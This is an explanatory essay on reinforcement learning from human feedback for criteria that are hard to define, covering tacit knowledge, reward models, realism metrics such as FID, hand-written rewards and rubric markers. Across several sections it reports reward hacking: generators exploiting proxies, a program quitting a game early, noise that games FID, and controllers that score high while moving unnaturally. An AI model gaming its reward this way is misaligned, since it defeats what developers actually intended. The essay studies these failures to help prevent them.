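# Using human judgement as a reward when quality is hard to define

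## What it means to judge quality without being able to define it

Many computer programs now produce things for people to judge, such as pictures, molecules, furniture designs and stories. Training such a program to improve requires a score for every output, with better outputs scoring higher, but for many of the qualities people care about, nobody knows how to write a rule for calculating that score. One alternative is to collect people's judgements and derive the score from them. When a program then learns by trial and error using this score, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its best-known products are the language models behind chatbots, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists uses in image generation, games and robotics.

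A program might generate a picture of a wooden chair in which the grain and lighting look right, but the two front legs merge halfway down and separate again just above the floor. Almost anyone can tell that something is wrong. The program is the *generator* (in reinforcement learning, the *policy*). The quality the picture should have is the *criterion*, in this case *plausibility*, which means looking like something that could exist or could have come about in the ordinary way. To train the generator to make plausible chairs, a developer needs a *reward function*, a rule that gives every output a number that training tries to raise.

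Suppose the developer writes a rule that gives full marks to any chair that meets the floor in four places. This rule is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the criterion. It is right on many outputs but wrong on some, such as the chair with the merged legs, which gets full marks. If training continues against this rule, the generator may well end up painting four neat feet under any muddled shape, and the score will keep rising while the chairs get no better. This is called *reward hacking*. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to rewards for things that usually accompany the real goal but have no value in themselves. One of their examples is a game-playing program that quits early to avoid losing points.

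A real proxy can be as crude as the invented one. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt to improve the tunes a small language model wrote. The code, released by OpenAI for preference learning, contained a rule that gave a fixed score of −1 to any sample with no full stop in a certain stretch of text. For English prose, this is a reasonable check that a sample ends like a sentence. But the tunes were in a letter notation that doesn't need full stops, so every one of them scored −1, and training could not work until the author found the rule and removed it.

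That repair was easy because the rule's purpose can be stated in a sentence. Criteria differ in how easily they can be stated and checked. A program can check some of them, such as whether any carbon atom in a generated molecule has more than four bonds. Others need a reader but can be put into words with little loss, such as the requirement that a meeting summary give the date of the next meeting. Some are *tacit*, meaning that people apply them reliably in judgement but cannot put them into words. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asked which poem was better. Readers will have a view, but they cannot look up the answer as they could look up who is president of the United States. Most criteria that matter in practice are mixtures of these kinds. A program can count a chair's legs and a written rule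 can require that each leg reach the seat, but a chair that passes both checks can still look wrong.

### Knowing a thing without being able to tell it

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that skilled perception normally involves applying a standard without knowing what it is. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, points out that people can pick a face they know out of a million and usually cannot say how. In his account, they attend *from* a great many clues *to* the thing the clues add up to. The clues affect what viewers see while their attention is elsewhere, and viewers cannot observe some of them at all, such as the tension in the eye muscles. He gives the example of looking at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. When the finger moves back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer, because the paper hides the surroundings that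 had kept its apparent size steady without the viewer noticing. Presumably the person looking at the chair likewise sees that it is wrong and only then looks for the reason.

Tacit knowledge can be learned. Polanyi notes that medical students struggle for weeks before they can see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and a teacher can show them examples but cannot give them the ability directly. Tacit knowledge can sometimes also be written as a formula. To stay upright, a cyclist who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt, but knowing this does not help a learner. Polanyi's examples therefore show that a good judge may be unable to state the rule, but leave open whether somebody else could work it out with patience and instruments.

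In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) argued that nobody can define words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish" by listing plain features. He agreed that these qualities depend on features anyone can see, like pale colours or curving lines, but denied that any list of them is ever enough to establish that the word applies. He compared these words with "intelligent", which also lacks a strict definition. The list of things relevant to intelligence is open-ended, but each counts in one direction only (being good at chess cannot count *against* someone's intelligence), and enough of them together settle the matter. This isn't true of "delicate", because a picture can have all the paleness and slimness one would expect of delicacy and still be insipid. The same patch of colour that makes one painting delicate may ruin another. Sibley thought a more precise vocabulary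 would not help, since the quality depends on the exact combination of features.

Sibley then imagined a man who has no eye for such things and hides this by working out rules. The man often says the right thing, but he is guessing, and a slight change in the object can make his rules fail at any moment. This describes a proxy well. But training a generator against a proxy amounts to a search for the changes that make it fail, whereas nobody in Sibley's story is looking for them.

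Sibley accepted that some features can rule an aesthetic term out. A painting consisting only of a few very pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. On his account, a list of conditions can show that a term doesn't apply, but not that it does. This carries over fairly well to chairs, since a leg that stops in mid-air is enough to reject one, while no number of passed checks guarantees that the whole looks right. But plausibility was not one of Sibley's terms, and it may be easier to reduce to a list of conditions than delicacy is. Whether a chair would hold a sitter depends on weight and joints, and an engineer can often explain why it looked wrong.

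### Skill or prejudice

A judgement that nobody can explain may reflect only habit, or a prejudice about what chairs should look like. Sibley himself accepted that disputes over aesthetic terms sometimes never get settled. Baker and Seltzer (1993), in *Evolving Line Drawings*, note that what people mean by "interesting" or "life-like" can vary drastically between people, and from moment to moment in the same person. Asking judges for their reasons won't show whether they are recognising quality, because an expert may be as unable to give reasons as someone who is merely prejudiced.

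An outcome that does not depend on the judge can settle whether a judgement they can't explain is knowledge. Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.) This can be called knowledge because the experimenters knew which syllables came before a shock, and the subjects' reactions matched. Similarly, someone can test a judgement about a chair by building it and sitting on it, and a chemist can test a judgement about a molecule by trying to make it.

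There is no such test for poems, and the evidence is weaker. We can check whether a judge makes the same choice when shown the same pair a week later, and whether strangers agree without conferring. We can also check whether the choice changes when we alter something that shouldn't matter, such as the author's name or which picture is on the left. Sibley noticed that critics who cannot prove a painting is unbalanced can often get other people to see it by pointing at a figure or a patch of light. This agreement is some evidence that the critic is right, although a persuasive critic could spread a prejudice in the same way.

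Judges can agree about quality and still be wrong. For example, people who had only seen chairs with four legs might unanimously reject a cantilever chair because it has no back legs, even though it holds a sitter well. They would discover their mistake only if someone sat in the chair.

### Realism, plausibility and preference

Even a skilled judge can answer the wrong question, because three questions about the chair are easy to confuse. *Realism* is whether the picture looks like a sample of existing things, such as photographs of actual chairs, and statisticians have ways to define it formally. *Plausibility* is whether the thing shown looks as if it could exist or work. *Preference* is whether somebody likes it.

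Realism, plausibility and appeal often don't go together in a picture. A crayon drawing of a sturdy chair that nobody has ever built is plausible but not at all realistic. A genuine photograph of a chair is realistic, but it may look impossible if it was taken from an angle at which two legs line up. Many people would enjoy a painting of a chair melting over the edge of a table, even though it is implausible. A picture of a grey plastic stacking chair can be both realistic and plausible, but few people would choose it as their favourite.

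With text, the gap between realism and preference appears when a language model is trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word of existing writing. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* explains that such a model has to imitate the bad writing in its training data along with the good, so success means producing something like the average. Its slogan for training on people's choices instead is "Likeable, not likely". Sibley, though, used "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, not personal liking.

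A judge asked about one quality may answer about another without noticing. Someone asked which of two chairs is more plausible may pick the prettier one, and the record will show the choice but not the reason. A model trained on many such choices will learn to score prettiness, and its developers will go on calling the result a plausibility score. Lambert adds that judges' preferences can shift over a long run of examples, and that a single score at best combines many dimensions of quality into one.

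### From picking by eye to training on predictions

The idea of letting people apply a criterion they cannot state is older than reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was used earlier in *interactive evolution*, which Takagi (2002), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, dates from the zoologist Richard Dawkins's work of 1986. Dawkins's program drew insect-like figures, called "biomorphs", from a short genetic code. The user picked the most pleasing figure, the program copied it with random changes, and the user picked again. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, bred plant forms and abstract images similarly. Programs that evolve solutions normally need a formula for fitness, but Sims had the viewer judge fitness because visual success is hard to measure automatically. Relying on a viewer limited the population size. He worked with 20 to 40 images at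 a time and let one or two reproduce, whereas a fully automatic search would commonly use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more.

According to McCormack (2020), artists were attracted by being able to use a powerful search without first turning their aesthetic judgement into something computable. Baker and Seltzer make the same point more generally, saying that users need only be able to apply their criteria, not state or even understand them. They cite a system by Caldwell and Johnston that had crime victims rate composite faces for likeness to a suspect, because people who recognise a face very well are often very bad at describing it.

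People get tired, though, and Takagi puts the practical limit at about ten or twenty generations. In Baker and Seltzer's drawing program, butterfly shapes that nobody had set out to make took a few minutes, while reaching a face took over an hour from random lines and between five and twenty minutes from an average face. Inconsistent judgements were less of a problem than fatigue. Takagi reports simulations in which fluctuations in people's ratings made almost no difference, mainly because outputs that a person cannot tell apart are equally good for the purpose, which makes the target broad.

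An obvious remedy for user fatigue was to have a machine learn the user's taste and continue without them. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, trained neural networks on a user's selections and used them to guide the evolution. Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, describe the success as minimal and attribute this to the networks taking every pixel of each image as input while having only a sparse set of selections to learn from. Takagi, writing eight years after the 1994 paper, doubted that anyone could completely model something as individual as personal taste, and preferred to keep the person in the loop.

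In current practice, people look at two outputs and choose the better one, which is called a *pairwise comparison*. Developers train a *reward model* on thousands of these choices to predict scores for outputs that nobody has judged. They then use the predicted scores to train the generator, the model that produces the outputs. This training can use millions of scores, far more than people could provide. Because the generator tends to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, developers may have people compare the new outputs and then train the reward model again. Christiano and colleagues used this loop in 2017 to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

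Using human judgement as a reward does not always improve a model's output. One attempt to get a model to write better tunes used about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds, but in a blind test the tuned model's pieces won only 93 of 210 comparisons. The author suspected that there were too few ratings, since some text tasks had needed up to 60,000, and also found that the reward model was easy to fool.

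A reward model is still a proxy, so the developer has to decide how hard to optimise against it. The gentlest method is *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one chair in a hundred has a fault that the reward model wrongly scores as excellent. A batch of four will include such a chair about 4% of the time. A batch of a thousand will include around ten, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Increasing n therefore improves true quality at first but later reduces it. Continuing past the peak is called *overoptimisation*.

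Training, unlike sampling, changes the generator itself, so developers want to know how much it has changed. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. To calculate it, developers take outputs from the trained generator, work out how many times likelier each one is than it was under the original generator, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two generators behave identically. It is measured in nats, where one nat corresponds to outputs that have become about 2.7 times likelier, and two nats to about 7.4 times. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. A generator that has learned to keep chair legs apart could have moved as far as one that has learned to paint four feet under a muddle. The measure is still useful because the judgements behind a reward model usually concern outputs close to the original generator's, and the further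 training moves away from those, the less reason there is to trust the reward model's score.

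## Deciding whether a formula can capture the criterion

Collecting judgements is slow, and a reward model fitted to them has faults that training can exploit, so a developer should first check whether a formula would do instead. Researchers have tried several formulas for realism. In *What makes an image realistic?* (2024), Theis explains why the usual candidates fail, then proposes a formula that he thinks is right but no computer can calculate. He counts an object as realistic if it appears to have come from a particular process. He represents that process by a *reference distribution* P, which gives every possible object the probability that the process would produce it. P might cover all photographs, or only photographs of chairs. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic if P describes handwritten digits, but not if P describes photographs of nature.

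### Probability and typicality

P(x), the probability of the object x, can be higher for an object that looks wrong than for a typical one. This makes it a flawed formula for the criterion, though it is the obvious candidate and much of the work on spotting anomalies treats a low P(x) as a sign that x did not come from P. For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. The chance of ten heads in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.0060, while the chance of one particular sequence with six heads, such as HHTHTHHTHT, is about 0.0012. Ten heads is about five times likelier, yet it looks rigged. Sequences with six heads turn up often only because there are 210 of them. A generator trained to raise P(x) would produce ten heads every time. Similarly, models of natural images generally give a high probability to a flat field of one colour.

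If a program is supposed to simulate a fair coin, counting heads would expose one that printed only heads. But a program that strictly alternated heads and tails would pass, so we would need a test for alternation, then one for the next pattern, with no natural place to stop. Any particular long sequence is very improbable, so if we allowed a separate test for each one, we would reject everything.

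*Typicality* is a cleverer candidate, which requires the probability that draws from P usually have rather than a high one. The average of −log P(x) over such draws is the *entropy* of P, and long sequences of independent draws nearly always average close to it. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so the unit is the bit.) The bent coin has an entropy of 0.97 bits per toss. A long run of heads averages only 0.74 bits per toss, so the test correctly rejects it. But 600 heads followed by 400 tails passes perfectly, because the order of the tosses doesn't affect the probability. The test is useless for a fair coin, because every sequence of a given length has the same probability and is therefore typical, including a thousand tails. Theis gives a similar example for images. If P is plain random noise, making a picture typical only changes its contrast and leaves any pattern in the pixels intact.

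He objects that both candidates describe x on the assumption that it came from P, when the problem is to find out whether it did.

### Comparing whole distributions

Measures that compare two distributions have worked better. A *divergence* is a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. If the divergence between a generator's distribution Q and the reference distribution P is zero, nobody could tell the generator's outputs from samples of P, however many they examined.

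A single chair, however, does not come with a Q. In a generative adversarial network, a generator trains against a second network, the *critic*, which learns to give high scores to generated images and low scores to real ones. For one common divergence, the best possible critic scores an image by log Q(x) − log P(x), plus a constant, so it has to change whenever the generator does. Theis blames this dependence for the instability common in such training. Another family of divergences needs no trained critic and compares the average features of two sets of examples, but it may need a very large number of examples to detect a defect in a reasonably sized image.

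### The universal critic

Theis keeps the comparison between two explanations but removes the need to know Q. The rival explanation becomes "some process that a computer program could carry out", with simpler programs counting for more. To write this down, list every distribution that a program can compute as Q₁, Q₂ and so on, give each a weight π that shrinks as its program gets longer, and add them up:

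S(x) = π₁Q₁(x) + π₂Q₂(x) + …

The score is then log S(x) − log P(x). A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of the shortest descriptions of things, turns this into something more intuitive. Up to a constant, −log S(x) equals K(x), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Substituting it gives what Theis calls a *universal critic*:

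U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

A high score means x is unrealistic. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to describe x in a code designed for P, and the second is the fewest bits any method needs. If x came from P, no other method should describe it in many fewer bits.

Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has −log P(x) = 1,000 bits. If the shortest program that prints 1,000 tails takes 30 bits, all tails scores 1,000 − 30 = 970. A sequence with no pattern has no program much shorter than itself, so its K is about 1,000 and its score is about 0. False alarms are rare because fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely sequences can score above 20. The critic also works for the bent coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. A thousand heads is that coin's most likely sequence, but it scores about 737 − 30 = 707,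 while a typical patternless sequence with 600 heads scores close to 0.

Theis defends the formula with a likelihood-ratio argument. It starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics about choosing between two fully specified explanations. For a given rate of false alarms, no test catches more fakes than one that compares the two probabilities. This justifies using a ratio of S to P instead of P alone, but it doesn't explain why S should be the rival. For that, Theis points out that S contains every computable Q with some weight π, so S(x) can never be less than π times Q(x). It follows that

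U(x) ≥ log Q(x) − log P(x) − log(1/π)

Someone who knew in advance which process made the fakes could beat the universal critic by at most log(1/π) bits, roughly the length of a description of that process.

The guarantee is weak when the description is long. For example, the only way to describe a generator that outputs photographs memorised from its training set is to list the photographs, so the critic does not reject it. Theis thinks this is right, since a person looking at one of those photographs would accept it too.

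Judging a batch is easier than judging one item, because evidence adds up across items while the penalty log(1/π) applies only once. Suppose each picture from a flawed generator supplies two bits of evidence on average, and describing the generator takes 100 bits, so the penalty is 100 bits. One picture may not supply enough evidence to exceed the penalty, but a thousand pictures supply about 2,000 bits. As the batch grows, the average score per picture approaches the KL divergence between the generator and P.

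A batch can also reveal a fault that no single item has. One patternless sequence of 1,000 tosses scores about 0. Ten copies of it score about 9,000, because a code designed for P needs 10,000 bits for ten sequences, while a program that stores one and repeats it needs only about 1,000. Similarly, a generator that always produced the same excellent picture of a chair would pass any test applied to one picture at a time. Theis notes that human raters usually see a stream of images and would easily notice the repetition.

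### What the critic leaves unsolved

Nobody can calculate K. To find the shortest program that prints x, we would have to run programs in order of length, but some never stop, and there is no general method for telling which ones will (the *halting problem*). Later mathematical work has made the idea more exact without making it practical. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) defines universal critics in the limit of arbitrarily long strings, and treats the formula with K as, at best, an approximation of one. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) describes the resulting standard, which requires decompressed data to have, in the long run, essentially every statistical regularity of the real data that a program could test for.

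We can at least put an upper limit on K, because any file compressor produces a description of x, though not necessarily the shortest. Theis cites experiments by Serrà and colleagues, who replaced K with the size of a compressed image file, such as a PNG. Researchers had been puzzled that image models gave pictures from other datasets a higher probability than pictures like those in their own training data. When the experimenters subtracted the file size, this effect almost disappeared. So even a rough substitute for K can help identify images unlike the training data.

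Theis considers it much harder to optimise against a formula than to detect odd images with it. For detection, the formula only has to flag flaws in images that already exist. During optimisation, a generator searches for outputs that score well, so the formula has to penalise every flaw the search could find. Theis adds that weaknesses in a formula often appear only once somebody starts optimising. The file-size result concerns detection, but a generator trained against the same score might learn to add faint noise that PNG compresses badly and an imperfect P hardly penalises. Theis leaves open whether anyone can make such a measure robust enough to optimise.

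Even if K were computable, we would still have to choose P. For photographs, there are plenty of examples and modern generators approximate P well, but a new kind of object has no examples. If P describes the chairs that existed before the first cantilever chair, that chair may well get a high score for unrealism. The score would be correct in the sense that the design did not come from the process behind the earlier chairs, but people can still sit on it. One could widen P to cover every chair that somebody could build, but specifying that distribution brings back the original problem of defining plausibility.

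The critic isn't a model of human perception either. A thousand binary digits of pi look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't recognise them, but a short program can print them, so the critic would reject them by a margin of hundreds of bits. Theis accepts this, describing his critic as an ideal observer who, given enough evidence, catches every flaw that people catch and also those they miss. He suggests that restricting S to fewer alternatives could represent human limits, but doesn't try to work out which alternatives people consider. A developer who wants chairs that look right to people would need to know that.

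### Metrics in current use

In practice, the usual measure of realism for generated images is the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. It uses Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, which turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers called features. The calculation finds the average features μ and their covariances Σ (how they vary together), once for a set of real images (r) and once for a set of generated ones (g), and then combines them:

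FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between two sets of images, usually with tens of thousands in each, so it can't score a single picture. With only one feature, it reduces to the squared difference between the two sets' averages for that feature plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. A lower FID is better. Unlike rewards learned from people's choices, FID contains no human judgements of quality.

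The evidence that FID tracks such judgements is mixed and mostly unfavourable. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 metrics with human evaluations and found that FID failed to reflect how realistic people found the images from diffusion models. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, took a public collection of images that people had rated for realism, sorted it into 24 groups by rating, and measured each group's distance from real photographs. They also had 24 people make 4,800 choices about which of two images had the more realistic texture, and used these choices to rank the sources of the images. In the table, −1 would mean that the metric's distance always shrinks as human ratings rise, and 0 would mean no relation.

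| Metric | What it compares | Rated images | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception features | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| KID | Inception features, with a different distance | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| CMMD | features from a network that matches images to captions | +0.04 | −0.68 |
| Gram-MMD | texture statistics from a general image network | −0.69 | −0.60 |
| TRIG | features from a network trained on textures | −0.75 | −0.75 |

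FID has the wrong sign in both columns, so on these images a better FID tended to go with lower human ratings. CMMD did well in one study and showed no relation in the other. TRIG does best, but Xu and colleagues designed it, and its performance depends on details of its training. When they left out added noise, one kind of artificial damage, its correlation with the pairwise choices went from −0.75 to +0.30.

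How well a metric agrees with human judgement depends heavily on which network supplies its features. *GICDM* (2026) reports almost no significant correlation between human scores and any of the metrics it tested when the features came from Inception, and *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) also calls the choice of network critical. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises findings that FID can mislead on pictures of faces, because it is sensitive to how well a set of images matches the mix of object types in Inception's training data. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested 15 metrics that compare a single image with an original. It checked them against people's ratings of images altered to fool a classifier, and none was reliable across all six methods of alteration.

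*WaiT for the Signal* (2026), however, found that a formula can partly match human judgement. It tested a variant of FID on images with known defects such as blur and noise, using about 1.13 million human judgements. It pooled the images into 116 groups by type of distortion, and the metric's ranking of the groups had a correlation of about 0.66 with the human ranking. That is respectable, but ranking types of damage by severity is a very different task from telling a good chair from a slightly wrong one.

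All of these studies concern detection. Optimising FID directly is a harder test of the metric, but it long seemed impractical because each training step would need tens of thousands of images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) made it practical by keeping running averages of the features. At first, the pictures improved along with the score. The best models reached an FID of 0.72, while real photographs from outside the reference set scored 1.68. Lower is better, so by this measure the generated pictures were more realistic than real photographs. But in a human study with 2,929 votes, the strongest generator, which had an FID of 0.77, still lost to real photographs.

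Yang and colleagues then deliberately used a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting model had an FID of 2.09, better than the 3.31 it started from, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, isolated FID's fault more cleanly. They left a generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, with the sole aim of lowering FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was plainly visible.

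Using several feature networks reduces the problem. Yang and colleagues propose averaging over six, but they checked the average against human votes because a generator might still exploit this broader metric. Gao and colleagues instead add a network that keeps learning to detect the remaining differences between real and generated images. This worked better than fixed networks alone, but the metric is no longer a fixed formula.

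### Rewards written by hand

Realism may be an unusually difficult criterion, and a developer with a narrower task might be able to simply write a reward for it. Reinforcement learning developers normally do this, usually by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams that described their process had adjusted their rewards until the program learned to drive satisfactorily.

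In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well experts design a reward when the criterion is completely known. They gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A simple reward of one point for every step without hunger is correct, and all the algorithms available to the participants could learn from it.

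Nearly all participants (97%) wrote something more elaborate, and 53% submitted a reward under which the best strategy was not the one they wanted. Many of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Because the algorithm adds up rewards over time, the best total under this seemingly sensible ranking came from standing at the water and drinking for ever. Most participants (83%) talked about rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

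A reward can also be faulty because it works only with the algorithm its designer tried. Booth and colleagues found one reward that led to a total score of about 232,000 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier attempt that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a later talk, *On Specification Data*, Booth said that experts are "bad at writing reward functions". The study covers one toy problem, and professionals normally have more than an hour to design a reward. But their problems are also harder, and they rarely have a correct answer to check against.

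Language models can now do much of this work. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the rewards they write and revise typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmarks. But the benchmarks also rely on hand-written formulas. In one set of tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained controllers, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand that earned comparable rewards. One hopped along facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

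Only two people did the rating, and both were authors of the paper. They agreed well on whether a task had been completed (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether the movement looked natural (0.54), which is the part the formulas left out.

### What makes a story idea plausible

Plausibility might still have a few measurable ingredients. Llano, Guckelsberger and colleagues looked for them in *What If A Fish Got Drunk?*, with the long-term aim of computing plausibility. They asked people to sort 28 short story ideas into four levels of plausibility, and analysed the answers of 19 participants. A program called the What-If Machine had generated 18 of the ideas, and most of the others summarised well-known books. In the lowest-rated example they list, a bicycle appears in a dog pound and becomes a dog that can drive a car. In the highest-rated, a wounded soldier must learn to understand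 a child to find true love.

The researchers had expected complicated ideas to seem less plausible. One of their examples was a summary of *Jane Eyre*, with its orphan, cruel aunt, harsh school and hidden wife. Every added event makes the story less probable, yet 18 of the 19 people rated it more plausible than not. One said, "All happening at once is unlikely but it's possible". So plausibility, at least in fiction, isn't the same as probability. Llano and colleagues give the example of a play in which a character bets on heads 92 times in a row and always wins, which an audience can accept but a newspaper reader would not.

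The judgements did seem to depend on how well the parts of an idea fitted together, how open it was to interpretation, and how familiar it felt. A statistical analysis of the sorting found three dimensions that accounted for 78% of the variation. The analysis did not label the dimensions, so four of the researchers matched them to these factors by looking at which ideas fell at each end. The fit between the parts was by far the largest, at 57%. The judges also often disagreed. Even with the levels merged into plausible, implausible and "don't understand", at least two-thirds of them agreed on only 68% of the ideas. For example, many found it implausible that respected senators would retire and join gangs, while others had heard of countries where it happens.

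These factors help to explain judgements that people have already made, but they would probably work badly as a reward. The researchers suggest ways of measuring them, such as using data on which words occur together to estimate how well the parts fit, but leave the testing to future work. A generator rewarded for the other two factors, familiarity and openness to interpretation, would probably retell a well-known story such as *Jane Eyre* or write vaguely, because those are the easiest ways to score well.

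### When a formula is enough

A formula is enough when it is the criterion itself. If a developer wants molecules in which no carbon atom has more than four bonds, every molecule that passes the count meets the criterion, even if the generator searched extensively to find it. The reward of one point for every step without hunger was also of this kind. A drug-likeness formula is insufficient because it is a proxy for how a molecule will behave in a body.

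The easiest way to test a formula that might stand in for the criterion is to try to cheat it. Before any training, someone should spend an afternoon making outputs that score well but are obviously wrong, like the humanoid that hopped backwards. The methods can be ridiculous, since a search for high scores will find those too. If one extra condition rules out the cheats, the formula may be worth repairing. If every repair allows a new cheat, as happened with the tests for suspicious coin sequences, the criterion probably has a tacit part that the formula leaves out.

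A formula that passes this check should then be tested with the generator. The developer optimises against it as hard as the real project will, mixes the highest-scoring outputs with ordinary ones, and asks people who can't see the scores to compare them. Good agreement with people on a fixed collection of images isn't enough, because none of those images came from a search that could exploit the formula's weaknesses. If people prefer the ordinary outputs, the formula is unsafe to optimise, though it may still be useful for rejecting obvious failures such as a chair leg that stops in mid-air. If they prefer the high-scoring ones, the formula is good enough for a search of that strength, but a longer or more powerful search needs a new comparison.

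## Writing the criterion as a checklist

If no formula passes that test, a developer can describe the criterion in words, usually as a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted items. A language model, called the *marker*, then reads an output and decides which items are true of it. Developers now commonly train on the resulting marks for tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice.

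*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of marks, one for each checklist item. Each item k has a weight wₖ, positive for something an answer should contain and negative for a fault. The mark gₖ is 1 if the marker decides the item is true of the answer, and 0 if not.

R = (Σ wₖgₖ over positive items + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative items) / Σ |wₖ| over all items

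An answer therefore earns the weight of every good point it includes and every fault it avoids, as a fraction of the total weight. One of the examples in their instructions to the marker is a one-sentence answer to the question of what causes the seasons. It gives the tilt of the Earth's axis and the changing angle of the sun as the causes. Suppose the rubric for this question has four items:

| Item | Weight | True of the answer? | Earned |
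|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons | 3 | no | 0 |
| Mentions that days are longer in summer | 1 | no | 0 |
| Contains a factual error | −3 | no | 3 |

The reward is 8/12, or 0.67. Adding a sentence saying that Chile has winter while Norway has summer would raise it to 11/12, or 0.92. Adding three accurate paragraphs on the history of the calendar would leave it unchanged, because no item penalises padding. A blank page would get 3/12, or 0.25, because it contains no errors.

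### How much of a preference fits into words

A rubric can reward only the qualities someone managed to write into it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much rubrics leave out. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements people had made in the ordinary course of things, such as upvoting a story, accepting a scientific paper or putting an article on a news homepage. They used these to build 42 tasks in seven fields, each to predict what people had chosen.

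They compared three ways of making the predictions. The first used only programs that calculate features of a text. The second added rubric items marked by a language model. Some of these items came from existing guidance, and others were proposed by language models that looked at examples for what might explain people's choices. For the third, they trained a language model directly on the texts and the choices, so nobody had to put the reasons into words.

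The table gives results for seven of the tasks. Each score is the chance that a predictor ranks a text people favoured above one they did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much of the trained model's margin above 0.5 the programs and rubric items could reproduce.

| What people chose | Programs | Programs and rubric | Trained model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles for a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
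| Accepted answers to programming questions | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Jokes, by upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Answers to maths questions, by votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Code changes to merge into a project | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Scientific papers, by citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Short stories, by upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The share captured, averaged over each field's tasks, was at least 85% in coding, maths, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Items such as misdirection predicted upvotes for jokes fairly well, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The gaps were largest for crowd votes and smallest for experts' selections. There was no gap for one editors' list of the year's best short fiction, but none of the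 predictors was very accurate on that list.

Of the 940 features the programs calculated, only 17 came from a real check, which ran a code change against its tests. Nearly all the others were surface statistics such as length, so the paper's label for the programs' share, "verifiable", overstates how much was checked.

The paper calls the remainder "tacit" but does not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Random noise can't explain it, because the researchers scored the predictors on texts kept out of training, where no predictor can anticipate noise. Noise and purely personal taste lower all three scores. But the researchers concede that they could not fully separate a preference people share without stating it from differences between individual raters.

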